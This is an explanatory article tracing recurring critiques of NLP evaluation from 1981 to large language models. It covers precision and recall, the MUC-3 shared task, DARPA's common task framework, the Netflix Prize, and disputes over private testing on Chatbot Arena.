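# Recurring critiques of evaluation in natural language processing, from the 1980s to large language models

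## What does it mean to evaluate a language system, and how has the practice changed?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to work with human language, for example to translate it, summarise it or answer questions in it. Evaluating such a program means finding out how well it does its task, usually by running it on examples for which people have already written the right answers and counting how often its answers match theirs.

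Researchers have disagreed about how to evaluate language systems since at least 1981. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on the subject from 1981 to 2024 and groups their criticisms into 22 recurring concerns. Many of these have come up again with large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word.

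### A program that finds company names

Suppose a team wants a program that marks every company name in news articles. The team collects some articles and asks people to mark the names by hand. These annotations are the gold standard, which means they count as correct even where people made mistakes. The team then divides the articles into three parts. The program learns from the training set, and the team uses the development set to compare versions of the program and adjust its settings. The team does not look at the test set until that work is finished. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, treat this as a fundamental principle, because a test is meant to predict how the program will do on text that nobody has seen yet.

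Something very close to this took place in 2003 as a shared task, an organised evaluation in which several groups run their systems on the same task, data and metric. The organisers, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, describe the English data in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. It consisted of Reuters news stories, with 946 articles for training, 216 for development and 231 for testing. The training and development articles came from August 1996 and the test articles from December. Annotators at the University of Antwerp labelled by hand the names of persons, locations and organisations, and a mixed class of other names. The test set held 1,661 organisation names.

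The team also needs a metric, a rule that turns the program's output into a number. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give accuracy, the share of answers that are right, as the most common choice. Accuracy is misleading when the thing sought is rare, as company names are in newspapers. The textbook's chapter on *Logistic Regression* describes a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that discuss its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but finds none of the 100.

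For tasks like this, researchers use precision and recall instead. Say the gold standard contains 100 company names. The program marks 80 phrases, and 60 of them match a gold name exactly. Precision is the share of marked phrases that are correct, and recall is the share of gold names that the program found:

Precision = 60 / 80 = 0.75

Recall = 60 / 100 = 0.60

It is easy to raise either number at the expense of the other. A program that marks only the one name it is surest of will probably have perfect precision, and a program that marks every possible phrase will have perfect recall. The F-measure therefore combines them. In its usual form, F1, it is their harmonic mean:

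F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.667

A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two values. The program that marks a single name, correctly, has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.01. An ordinary average would give it 0.505, while its F1 is 0.02. There is also a general formula, with a weight β that the evaluator chooses:

Fβ = ((β² + 1) × precision × recall) / (β² × precision + recall)

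The example program's score drops to 0.625 with β = 2, which favours recall, and rises to 0.714 with β = 0.5, which favours precision. The right setting depends on the use. Resnik and Lin contrast a lawyer, whose argument can fail because of one overlooked ruling, with someone looking up gardening tips, who does not need every article on the web and would rather not read irrelevant ones.

Small decisions in the scoring rule matter too. The 2003 task accepted only exact matches, so a program that marks "Steel" where the gold standard has "Acme Steel" makes two errors, a wrong phrase and a missed name. If 8 of the 20 wrong phrases in the example were near misses of this kind, leaving them unmarked would have raised the program's F1 to 0.698.

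Whether 0.667 is a good score depends on the baseline, a simple or earlier system to compare the new one against. The baseline in 2003 was little more than a lookup list. It marked a phrase as a name only if the phrase had appeared in the training data as a name of exactly one type. On the English test set, it reached a precision of 71.91%, a recall of 50.90% and an F1 of 59.61. The best of the sixteen competing systems, a combination of several learning methods, had an F1 of 88.76. The weakest, a neural network, scored 60.15, only 0.54 points above the baseline.

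### Kinds of evaluation, and two demands on all of them

So far the example has involved only intrinsic evaluation, which scores the output itself. Extrinsic evaluation measures the effect of the output on a larger task or on users. If the name finder is part of a news search engine, the team can run the engine with and without it and compare the search results. It can also time analysts as they answer a set of questions. Intrinsic tests are cheaper, since they need only the output and an answer key, and they are easier to automate. Resnik and Lin add that even a laboratory test with real users cannot completely predict how well a technology will work once people use it for their own work.

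Evaluations also differ in how much of the system the evaluator examines. Palmer and Finin (1989), in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, define black-box evaluation as measuring what a system does by its inputs and outputs alone. Anyone can evaluate the name finder this way by giving it articles and checking the names it returns. Glass-box evaluation examines the components and inner workings, and often only the builder can do it. It might reveal, for example, that most of the name finder's mistakes start in its first step, when it labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Palmer and Finin point out that the two approaches overlap, because a black-box test of one component is also a glass-box test of the whole system.

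Any evaluation should be reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If a second team of annotators marks the same test articles and the program's F1 moves by ten points, the first score was not very reliable. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can be very reliable and still have little construct validity. The lookup list of 2003 would get exactly the same score every time it ran on the same test set, but that score would not show that the list could recognise a name, because it could only repeat names from the training data.

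### Recurrence and rediscovery

Dhar and colleagues ask how far today's critics of LLM evaluation are "reinventing wheels". This could mean recurrence, where someone makes the same argument again about new systems, or rediscovery, where they do so without using the earlier work.

A researcher in 2026 might complain that an LLM's high F1 does not mean that analysts work faster, cite the people who made the same complaint about older extraction programs, and check whether their remedy still works. This is recurrence, and it can be useful because a new type of system may well bring back an old fault. A researcher who works out the argument from scratch, and then designs a remedy that others have already tried, has rediscovered the complaint.

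*Citation Amnesia* (2024), a study of how far back papers in NLP and other fields cite, treats some forgetting as acceptable because it can make room for new ideas, but argues that too much leads researchers to reinvent concepts and methods needlessly. It can be hard to tell whether a missing citation reflects this harmful kind of forgetting. The omission suggests that the author did not know the earlier work, but the idea may also have become so familiar that nobody thinks to credit it.

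### From demonstrations to agents

Before the 1980s, researchers mostly showed that a system worked by demonstrating it or by listing sentences it could handle. Many did not discuss evaluation at all. In *Evaluation for Change*, Bommasani (2022) observes that early papers by Aravind Joshi, one of the field's pioneers, did not mention it, including one as late as 1983. There was little to compare, because each group wrote rules by hand for its own narrow task. A demonstration on well-chosen inputs could also hide many flaws.

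In the 1980s language systems slowly began to move from the laboratory to the marketplace, and it became awkward that nobody could say which was better. According to Palmer and Finin, even groups that did test their systems often compared them only with earlier versions of the same systems. Researchers held the first workshops on the problem, including one in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988, and longer surveys followed. *CLARE*, a report on a language-processing project, summarizes one such study from the early 1990s, which found that the field's evaluation methods were still relatively underdeveloped.

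Meanwhile, the US government had started funding shared tasks. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* (Ruder, 2021) dates the first speech-recognition benchmarks to 1986, funded by the defence research agency DARPA and coordinated by the standards institute NIST. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems, and a leaderboard is a public list that ranks systems by their benchmark scores. *Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences*, by Sundheim and Chinchor, recounts that these conferences on extracting facts from text began in 1987 with no defined task or metric and had both by 1989. The TREC workshops on document search followed in 1992. Systems now had to handle real messages and news stories instead of sentences picked by their builders, so organisers tested them on unseen text, using the same answer key for every system.

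Answer keys work less well for translations and summaries, where many different outputs can be right. By about 2002, translation programs were learning from large collections of translated text, and their developers wanted to test each small change without waiting for human judges. BLEU met that need for translation, and ROUGE soon followed for summaries. Both are automatic metrics that count the word sequences an output shares with texts written by people.

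Pre-training changed evaluation next. Antoine (2026), in *Evaluation and Assessment as Complementary Frameworks*, describes how developers stopped building each system from scratch for its task. They first trained a network such as Google's BERT to predict missing words in ordinary text, then trained it a little further for each task. Since one network could now serve many tasks, evaluators wanted to know how well its abilities carried over from one to the next. GLUE, introduced in 2018, tested models on a collection of language-understanding tasks and averaged the results. Ruder notes that models took more than 15 years to outperform people on some classic benchmarks, but about a year on GLUE.

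Then the extra training for each job became optional as well. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a written instruction and a few examples. This made benchmarks cheaper to build, because they no longer needed a large training set; Bommasani mentions that SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark of 2016, had devoted more than 80,000 examples to training, about 80% of the total. It also meant that users could ask one model for almost anything, and no single test covers that. Evaluators now use a mixture:

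- Question sets test knowledge and reasoning. A well-known one, MMLU, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, from medicine to law.
- Preference votes deal with open-ended requests. People see two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the votes add up to a ranking.
- LLM judges are models that score other models' output. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, drew on 14,171 papers and found that in 2025 LLM judges appeared in more papers on text generation than human evaluation did. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (2026), another survey of that field, dates their rise to 2023 and finds that they still mostly supplement human judges.
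- Agent tasks are for LLMs that can act by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a supplier's ordering system. Here the evaluator sets a job and checks whether the agent got it done.

Finding company names can also be one step in a larger task. Antoine imagines a user who asks a model to read a long financial document, identify the companies in it, extract the relevant performance figures and present them as slides with charts. Precision and recall are still roughly adequate for evaluating the names. But Antoine doubts that anyone could say what a gold standard would look like for the choice of figures and the quality of the charts, or that two equally competent experts would agree on one.

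## What did the first critics object to?

Antoine's problem is that nobody can write an answer key for a set of slides. The critics of the early 1980s mostly worked on database interfaces, much simpler programs that let people question a database in ordinary English. A user might ask how many hours a certain plane was out of service in January 1971, and the program would look up the figure in the maintenance records. It was usually easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one, but the critics still had plenty of objections.

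### The 1981 panel

In 1981 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scientific society, held a panel on evaluating natural language interfaces to databases. Its chair, Sondheimer, complained in *Evaluation of Natural Language Interfaces to Database Systems* that researchers usually only listed typical questions or constructions that their system processed correctly. They did not discuss how important these were or list what the system could not handle. Readers therefore could not tell whether a program that answered 30 questions had failed on three others or on 300. A few groups had begun to do better by trying their systems on real users. Damerau's *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System* printed all 788 questions that a city planning department had put to one system in 1978.

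The panellists disagreed more about who should judge than about whether to evaluate. Thompson, in *Evaluation of Natural Language Interfaces to Data Base Systems*, wanted users to be the final judges. Evaluations of machine translation had ranged from 35% acceptable, when linguists judged it, to 90%, when users did. Thompson's own study found that users could get what they needed from clumsy, incomplete translations, partly because they already knew the subject.

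Thompson also saw limited value in any evaluation that ignored the inputs a system failed to parse (analyse grammatically). In Thompson's experiments, people used a system called REL to plan the loading of cargo onto navy ships. It parsed 1,093 of their 1,615 messages, about two thirds. Unknown words accounted for 36% of the errors and syntax for only 14%, so the builders had reason to work on the dictionary, which they could not have learned from the success rate alone. Thompson counted each failure once and recorded a message with both faults as a vocabulary error.

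Tennant, in *What Makes Evaluation Hard?*, also distrusted success rates, because they depend on how users divide up their questions. To get a plane's monthly hours out of service for 1971, one user might ask twelve easy questions, one for each month, while another asks a single question covering the whole year. If the program understands all of these but not the next question each user asks, the first user's success rate is 12 out of 13, or 92%, and the second's is 1 out of 2, or 50%, although both have the same information. When Tennant tested PLANES, an interface to aircraft records, the users whose questions it understood most often were less successful at solving their problems, because they spent so much time on easy, repetitive questions.

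The choice of problems also affected success rates. Tennant asked people who knew the subject, but had never used PLANES, to write problems for others to solve with it. The problems were reasonable, but most needed concepts that the system did not cover, and users had very low success rates. They did much better on problems that Tennant wrote with PLANES's strengths in mind. Tennant concluded that success rates mean little unless the evaluator can describe how well the problems match the system's coverage.

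In *Selective Planning of Interface Evaluations*, Mann wanted evaluators first to say who would use their results, and not to evaluate if they could not name anyone. An organisation that might buy a system needs a simple overview of it, and may not need a formal evaluation. Mann noted that telephone companies had sold their service without any comprehensive study of its effectiveness. Developers and other researchers need many separate, detailed findings that help them understand how the system functions. Mann thought that they had the most to gain and that a single evaluation was unlikely to serve both groups.

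Mann called generalization the key problem, and even a well-aimed evaluation faced it. The easiest conclusion to defend covers only the particular users, questions and computer load in the test, but those conditions will never occur together again. A broader conclusion would be more useful but much harder to support. Mann had no general solution. He thought the best an evaluator could do was to state what had probably caused the results, since readers would draw causal conclusions anyway and were less able to get them right.

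Mann also described evaluations that work like military inspections, where the benefit comes from the threat of inspection and nobody needs the results. But people learn what the inspector looks for, and the exercise can become irrelevant over time.

### Claims that were too vague to check

Three years later, McCarthy (1984) raised the complaint about selective reporting again, this time about artificial intelligence as a whole. *We Need Better Standards for AI Research* called the problem the "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome, after the boast of a child on a bicycle. Papers with this syndrome report only that a computer has done something for the first time. They often include just one sample problem, so readers may suspect that the author tuned the program to solve it and does not know whether it would solve others.

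McCarthy wanted authors to state how general their programs were and referees to try the programs where possible. He argued that repeating other people's experiments should be normal and would suit beginning graduate students, who would enjoy finding a simple example that a program was supposed to solve but couldn't. He also valued discovering a mechanism above an impressive performance. His example was alpha-beta, a method that lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot change its decision. Without it, a program that could have examined a thousand positions must sometimes examine the square of that number, a million. The method is useful to anyone who writes such programs, regardless of how well the first program to use it plays.

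People working on language systems often did not believe each other's claims to generality, so McCarthy offered a challenge. He would supply an alphabetical list of the words in a news story and in some questions about it. The builders could prepare their system for that vocabulary, but had to describe its limitations before they saw the story and the questions. The result would show how many questions the system could answer and how well its builders understood it. McCarthy added that such challenges were no substitute for scientific criteria.

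Researchers cannot easily say how general a program is when they have no shared names for the problems it might face. Read, Quilici and colleagues (1988), in *Evaluating Natural Language Systems*, asked what it meant to say that a system "handles ellipsis". Ellipsis is the omission of words that the listener can fill in, as when someone asks "Which ships are in port?" and then "And tomorrow?" There are many kinds, and a program that handles one may fail on another. Even a small change in wording can make a program fail. In "I heard an earthquake singing in the shower", a program can work out that the speaker is singing, because earthquakes do not sing. The same rule gives the wrong answer if "singing" is changed to "sing".

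Read and colleagues were collecting such examples from the research literature and sorting them by type, so that an author could claim to handle types 1, 2 and 3 of ellipsis but not yet 4 and 5. They thought this would be more informative than the pass-or-fail test suites that others had started to use. They had several hundred examples but estimated that they had covered only 10% of the relevant literature.

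A list of failures still does not show how much each one matters. Guida and Mauri, in *A Formal Basis for Performance Evaluation of Natural Language Understanding Systems* (1984), built importance into the score:

Error = Σ μ(e) × ρ(e) / Σ ρ(e)

Here e is an expression that someone might type, and each sum covers all expressions up to a chosen length. The value μ(e) measures how far the system's interpretation is from the correct one, from 0 for perfect understanding to 1 for the worst misunderstanding. The value ρ(e), also between 0 and 1, is the importance of getting that expression right. Suppose a system completely misunderstands 20 of 100 requests and gets the rest right. If all requests are equally important, its error is 0.20. If the 20 misunderstood requests have an importance of 1 and the other 80 have an importance of 0.2, its error is 20 / (20 + 16), or about 0.56.

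The formula specifies what the evaluator must decide but gives no guidance on how to decide it. Read and colleagues pointed out that in practice people have to assign importance to categories of input, and that those categories are difficult to identify. A system that handled five types of ellipsis but not the one its user most needed would be of little use.

In a 1986 survey, *Evaluation of natural language processing systems*, Guida and Mauri considered borrowing measures from software engineering, but found that efficiency, correctness, reliability and adequacy all failed to capture what was distinctive about language systems. Correctness, for example, usually means that a program meets its specification, and nobody has a complete specification of English.

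### Evaluation at every stage

In 1988 two AI researchers argued that most evaluation started too late. They divided a research project into five stages and attached questions to each, including these:

1. Refine the topic to a task. Is the task still typical of a wider class? How will the researchers know when they have succeeded?
2. Design the method. What does it assume, and when won't it work?
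3. Build a program. Is it tuned to one example? Can the researchers already predict how it will perform?
4. Design experiments. Are the examples varied enough to support a general claim? What standard will the researchers compare the program with?
5. Analyse the results. Why does the program work, or fail? What happens if someone changes it slightly?

Most people thought of evaluation as only the fifth stage. The pair knew from experience how this could go wrong. One of them had helped build a program that assembled investment portfolios, with a vague plan to compare its portfolios with a professional's. But many different portfolios can be good for the same investor, and the program's never matched the professional's. By the time the builders saw that the comparison would not work, it was too late to design another.

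The two researchers cared more about why a method worked than about how well it scored, because an explanation helps others decide what to try next. One way to learn why a program works is to remove a part and see what changes. They had run 125 experiments on different configurations of a program for mechanical design, partly for this purpose. Many AI programs of the time stopped working if any part was missing, so for those programs they suggested replacing the part with a deliberately crude version. They also wanted journals to require evaluation and to publish negative results, which Thompson had considered as important as positive ones.

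### The Wayne workshop

About 50 people from universities, industry and government attended the Wayne workshop that December. According to Palmer and Finin, it rested on two premises. The first was that people could discuss evaluation in general, without saying whether a system answered questions or processed messages, as long as they defined its task as pairs of inputs and outputs. The second was that there were two basic kinds of evaluation, black-box and glass-box.

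The participants then agreed that black-box evaluation could be useful for database question-answering and for message understanding (extracting set facts from short reports). Programs for understanding general text or dialogue were still too immature to test. Among the components of a system, syntax seemed the most ready, because evaluators could compare a program's analysis of a sentence with one that people had marked as correct. This idea soon became the Treebank project at the University of Pennsylvania, which set out to annotate a large body of text with its grammatical structure.

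Semantics, the analysis of meaning, was the least ready for evaluation. Nearly every group represented the meaning of a sentence in its own way, so there could be no common answer key. Palmer and Finin concluded that such systems could be compared only by giving them a task, and that even then a good result might have little to do with how well they represented meaning. This weakened the first premise somewhat, since there were no agreed outputs for meaning until someone had picked an application.

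The message-understanding evaluation of June 1989 showed that a task score can reward robustness over linguistic coverage. Palmer and Finin observed that a robust system covering 60% of linguistic phenomena could outscore one that covered 80% but worked only under ideal conditions. Suppose that every message contains five constructions, each carrying one fact, and that a system's failures are independent. A robust system that handles 60% of constructions and skips those it does not know recovers 60% of the facts. A fragile system that handles 80% but returns nothing unless it can analyse the whole message succeeds on only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of messages, and so recovers about 33% of the facts.

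Palmer and Finin thought this was the right result for mature systems, because end users want answers and do not care how a program finds them. It is less helpful to developers, because the score would not show whether the fragile system needed only a better way of recovering from errors. Hobbs (2004), in *Some Notes on Performance Evaluation for Natural Language Systems*, gives a similar example. A simple method of working out what pronouns refer to might be right in 90% of cases and have reached its limit, while a method based on reasoning is right in 40% but could eventually overtake it.

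Task-based tests were also expensive. Developers had to fit their system to a complete application before they could run one, so they could not use these tests to measure progress from month to month. Of the task-based comparisons that the working groups proposed, only message understanding had funding, which limited what was tested.

### The system and its setting

The most thorough critique of the period was *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (1993), a 187-page report from Cambridge by Galliers and Spärck Jones. They reviewed the field's practice and concluded that its evaluation methods needed much more development, especially to account for the tasks and settings in which people used the systems. Spärck Jones summarised the approach in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994).

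The basic terms of evaluation are easy to confuse. Performance factors are everything that influences a result. They include system parameters, such as a program's grammar or dictionary, and environment variables, such as the type of text it receives or the skill of the person who corrects its output. A setup is a system together with the people who work with it. King (1993) explains why the setup matters with a railway timetable program, which has very different requirements if the public uses it instead of a travel office clerk.

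Spärck Jones illustrates the method with PlanS, an imaginary program for teaching architecture students. A teacher specifies a house, perhaps with four bedrooms and a tile roof, and the student draws a plan on the screen. The student can type questions in English, for example about the price of bricks, and the program criticises the finished plan. Here are two ways to evaluate it:

| | The whole setup | The English interface alone |
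|---|---|---|
| Question | Does PlanS help students grasp planning concepts quickly? | Is typed English better than menus? |
| Environment variables | Students' exposure to planning concepts and experience with computers | The students, the design problems and the rest of PlanS |
| System parameters | Students' working habits, session length, graphics, quality of the criticism | Vocabulary and sentence types, or the labels and options in the menus |
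| Measures | Time taken to reach an acceptable plan | Judges' ratings of the plans and students' ratings of the interface |
| Comparison | Times of last year's best students | A menu interface built for the test |

In the first evaluation, the students' working habits are part of the system, but in the second, the students are part of the environment. An evaluator who does not decide at the start where the students belong may credit the program with an improvement that came from them. The two evaluations also test different things, so if students learn quickly with PlanS, that does not show that the English interface helped them.

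To separate the possible causes, Spärck Jones arranges the tests in a grid, with environment variables on one side and system parameters on the other. Each run combines one set of conditions with one version of the system. The interface evaluation above has two runs, English and menus. But beginners might do better with menus and experienced students with English, so the evaluator should vary the students too, and probably the problems. Two interfaces, two levels of student and three levels of problem difficulty make 12 runs. Spärck Jones acknowledges that this method can require many runs, and notes that long-term projects in document search had carried out thousands.

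In *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, Walter reviewed the later book version in 1998 and found the method valuable for making evaluations clear, comparable and repeatable, but objected that it avoided the central problem of defining criteria for comparing systems, leaving them to be worked out case by case. The objection is accurate, but Spärck Jones considered this unavoidable because the same program could need quite different criteria in different settings. This remains a practical difficulty for a funder who has ten systems to compare and wants one set of criteria for all of them.

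By 1994 the US defence research agency was running large evaluations that supplied just that. Spärck Jones acknowledged their scale and the hard work behind them, but described them as laboratory experiments. Nobody had shown that the data in the tests of message understanding and spoken questions represented real use. The organisers assumed that a system with a higher score would be more useful in practice.

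### Objections in print by 1994

- Researchers list what their systems can do and leave out the failures, as Sondheimer complained in 1981.
- Experts and users can judge the same output very differently, a problem that Thompson had met in machine translation.
- Tennant showed that a success rate depends on how people phrase their questions and on who chose the problems.
- Results may not hold beyond the conditions of the test, which Mann considered the key problem.
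- Mann also warned that people learn to prepare for the inspection.
- McCarthy suspected that authors tuned programs to their own examples, and wanted other people to repeat the experiments.
- A plain count of errors treats trivial and serious ones alike, so Guida and Mauri weighted them by importance.
- Claims to "handle" a phenomenon are too vague to compare, according to Read and colleagues.
- Palmer and Finin found that task scores give developers too little information about how a system got its results.
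- Evaluators neglect the setting in which people will use a system, and Spärck Jones saw this even in the largest evaluations of the time.

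## What did shared tasks and leaderboards solve, and what did they distort?

The evaluations that Spärck Jones called laboratory experiments had already answered some of these objections. One such evaluation was the third Message Understanding Conference (MUC-3), which a US Navy research centre organised in 1990 and 1991.

### How MUC-3 worked

Fifteen groups completed the evaluation, including companies such as General Electric and universities such as Massachusetts. Their systems had to read news reports from Latin America and fill in a form, called a template, for every terrorist incident. The template had slots for details such as the date, type of attack, perpetrators, victims and place. In one report, three armed men had forced a Colombian senator out of his car at a traffic light in Medellín. The correct template recorded a kidnapping on 3 April 1990 and named the senator, the city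 and the Extraditables, a group that had claimed responsibility.

Sundheim, in *Overview of the Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference*, describes the procedure, which took about seven months:

1. Define the task. The organisers wrote rules for what counted as terrorism. A bomb in a restaurant did, but dynamite thrown at a police station was guerrilla warfare. About half the articles contained nothing to report, although a keyword search had picked out all of them. One had matched on the phrase "social explosion".
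2. Prepare the training data. In October 1990 the groups received 1,300 articles and divided them up. Each group spent at least two person-weeks filling in templates by hand, and together these became the answer key.
3. Rehearse. The groups tried their systems on 100 new articles in February, then met to settle problems with the rules. They also had the scoring program, so they could check their progress at home.
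4. Test. In May each group froze its system before collecting another 100 unseen articles, and had a week to return the results. If the system crashed, it had to go on to the next article.
5. Score. A correct entry earned one point and a partly correct one, such as "Colombia" without "Medellín", earned half. Each group scored its own output first.
6. Meet. Each group explained how its system worked and what had gone wrong. The participants also decided to have the results checked. After the conference, two volunteers rescored everything, with the names removed, to make the official scores as consistent as possible.

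The leading systems found 40–50% of the expected information (recall), and 55–65% of what they produced was correct (precision). Sundheim also compared the final answer key with the first drafts of the two people who wrote it. The weaker of the two had a recall of 87% and a precision of 91%. Other trained people would probably have scored lower.

Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman (1993) write in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* that before 1987, researchers working on these systems had no notion of a blind test. At MUC-3 the organisers chose the test articles. This kept groups from listing only their successes, which Sondheimer had complained about, or tuning their programs to the one story they would report on, which McCarthy had suspected. Groups that had compared their systems only with earlier versions could now compare them with fourteen other systems.

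Other complaints still applied. A correct entry earned one point regardless of its importance, and no analyst tried to use the output. It was also hard to tell why a system had done well. Chinchor and colleagues had hoped to learn which techniques worked best, but concluded that the results did not support recommending one approach over another. They could say that pattern matching did poorly without some linguistic analysis, and that good systems could extract some information from sentences they could not fully analyse.

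### Why American funders wanted it

Shared tasks became common in the United States partly because funders had stopped trusting researchers. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce wrote that most builders of speech recognisers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said they spent a lot of time and money on elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything definite from the failures.

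In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the speech researcher who joined IBM in 1972, Liberman credits Jelinek's group with the idea of comparing different methods on the same training and test data, using a metric fixed in advance. Charles Wayne adopted this idea when he started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, where research groups competed as well as methods. At first the main purpose was to convince sceptics that DARPA would not pay for glamour and deceit again. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, believes nobody in America could have funded any other kind of programme at the time.

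Many researchers complained that the constant tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But Liberman thinks the method soon proved useful. Newcomers got a well-defined task and the data to work on it, and groups began to share goals and assumptions. Funders could see gradual progress, which justified decades of support even without a successful product. Many small improvements, without any major breakthrough, eventually made speech recognition and machine translation usable.

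In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician Donoho considers this "common task framework" the crucial and unappreciated reason for the success of predictive modelling in general. It speeds up research partly because an automatic score gives quick feedback, so a group that tries ten changes in a day can keep the two that help and drop the rest. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how researchers who had disliked being tested began testing their own systems every hour, and how some groups joined in without DARPA funding.

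Shared data can also reveal that a method works less well than its inventors thought. Orr and Kang give an example from the early 1960s, when two researchers at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. One character-recognition method with a published accuracy of 78.4% got only 19.6% on the new data. The new handwriting may have been harder, but nobody could have guessed the size of the drop from the published figure.

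It is hard to say how much of the later progress came from shared tasks, because computers became faster and text more plentiful over the same decades. The case that shared tasks helped keep funding going is stronger, since they gave funders evidence that did not depend on the researchers' own accounts.

### What taking part did to research

Taking part in MUC-3 took each group about a person-year of work. DARPA funded about two thirds of the groups, but covered at most half of their costs. By the end, the developers did not want to spend another year adapting their systems to a new subject, and MUC-4 in 1992 kept terrorism as its subject. Groups that could put in more work also had some advantage. General Electric, New York University and the University of Massachusetts each spent more than a person-year and finished among the leaders, although another company, BBN, did about as well with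 six person-months.

A second worry was that groups would work on their scores instead of their research. Two of the organisers, Sundheim and Chinchor, shared this worry. They wrote in 1993 that avoiding quick fixes took discipline when so much effort went into just getting through the evaluation. They saw little use in asking research groups to turn their systems into products tuned to one subject.

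An experiment at MUC-3 accidentally revealed this kind of tuning. The organisers took phrases such as "Venezuelan President Carlos Andrés Pérez" and moved the description into a separate simple sentence, "Carlos Andrés Pérez is the Venezuelan President", expecting this to be easier for systems to process. Two groups tried it, and both systems lost about 5 points of recall and 9 of precision. Both skipped sentences built around "is". This was sensible for the task, because such sentences seldom contained anything relevant in these articles, but it was not much use for understanding English.

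The MUC-4 organisers checked whether systems had adapted too closely to the events of one period by adding 100 articles written up to two years before the others. The systems had not, since they scored about the same on the older articles. The check did not test how they would do on another subject.

The research institute SRI had a more mixed experience. MUC-3 pulled the group away from its own research question, but also exposed a step that its program could not do without help. In *The TACITUS System*, Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues explain that they had built the program to study how a reader draws inferences from a text. They used to pick the correct grammatical analysis of each sentence by hand and pass it to the part of the program that interested them. They could not do this with unseen text, so they put more effort into rules of thumb for choosing an analysis automatically. They did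 not think this was the ideal approach, but found it remarkably successful. Their new parser could attempt sentences of 60 words, whereas the old one had failed on those longer than 15 or 20. TACITUS had the highest precision at MUC-3.

Competition might also lead everyone to copy the winner. This had not happened by 1991, when Chinchor and colleagues found a "healthy diversity" of approaches among the best systems. Two years later, Sundheim and Chinchor thought designs had grown further apart, as some groups dropped deep analysis for quick, shallow methods and others kept it. But a few years is too short to rule out convergence, and all these designs were still competing on the same task.

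The task of extracting facts from news articles reflected what the government needed. Researchers had a say in how the evaluation worked, since they sat on the planning committee and helped write the answer key. But the articles came from a government service that monitored foreign news, and the rules for what counted as relevant were based on the interests of an imaginary terrorism analyst. According to Sundheim and Chinchor, extracting facts was a good way to show what the technology of the time could do, but a less good way to direct attention to the hard, general problems of language.

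### When the ranking becomes the goal

Groups at MUC-3 had to explain their systems to one another after the test, whereas many leaderboards require only the score. Orr and Kang see the Netflix Prize as an important step towards this. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, announced the prize in 2006, offering $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, and a public leaderboard showed their progress.

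The team that won the Netflix Prize in 2009 combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the result. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running something so complex. The leaderboard had correctly measured progress in predicting ratings, but those predictions had also become less useful to Netflix, which had started streaming films in 2007 and could now see what people watched and when they stopped.

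A ranking by accuracy also leaves out what each result cost. If one model gets 90.1% and another gets 90.0% at a tenth of the price, the first ranks higher, although most users would probably choose the second. Orr and Kang add that such rankings omit the human labour and energy that go into large models.

Rankings can also narrow what researchers work on. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, argue that the pursuit of record scores leaves less room for cooperation between competitors and for work with other disciplines. They also fear that chasing records could lead to claims of superhuman performance, then to disappointment and another collapse in funding. Wayne had introduced regular scoring to help the field recover from an earlier collapse.

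### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for LLMs that began in 2023, seemed to avoid some of these problems because it has no fixed questions. Visitors type their own requests and vote between two anonymous models. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then gives each model a strength, π, such that

Probability that A beats B = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of the votes between them. The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as they are linked through comparisons with other models. The arena converts the strengths into scores, usually above 1,000.

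Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private and published the score of only one. In a three-month period shortly before Meta released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main arena and Google had 10. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

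Most of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the arena. They started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. Their stake in the outcome is a reason to check their claims, and the arena's operators disputed several of them.

One dispute was about data. A company can see the visitor's request whenever its model takes part in a contest, so companies that test more models get more requests to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. In their reply, the operators, now called Arena, objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The study's own total for open models is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. It includes 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that people can download but whose makers do not release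 everything.

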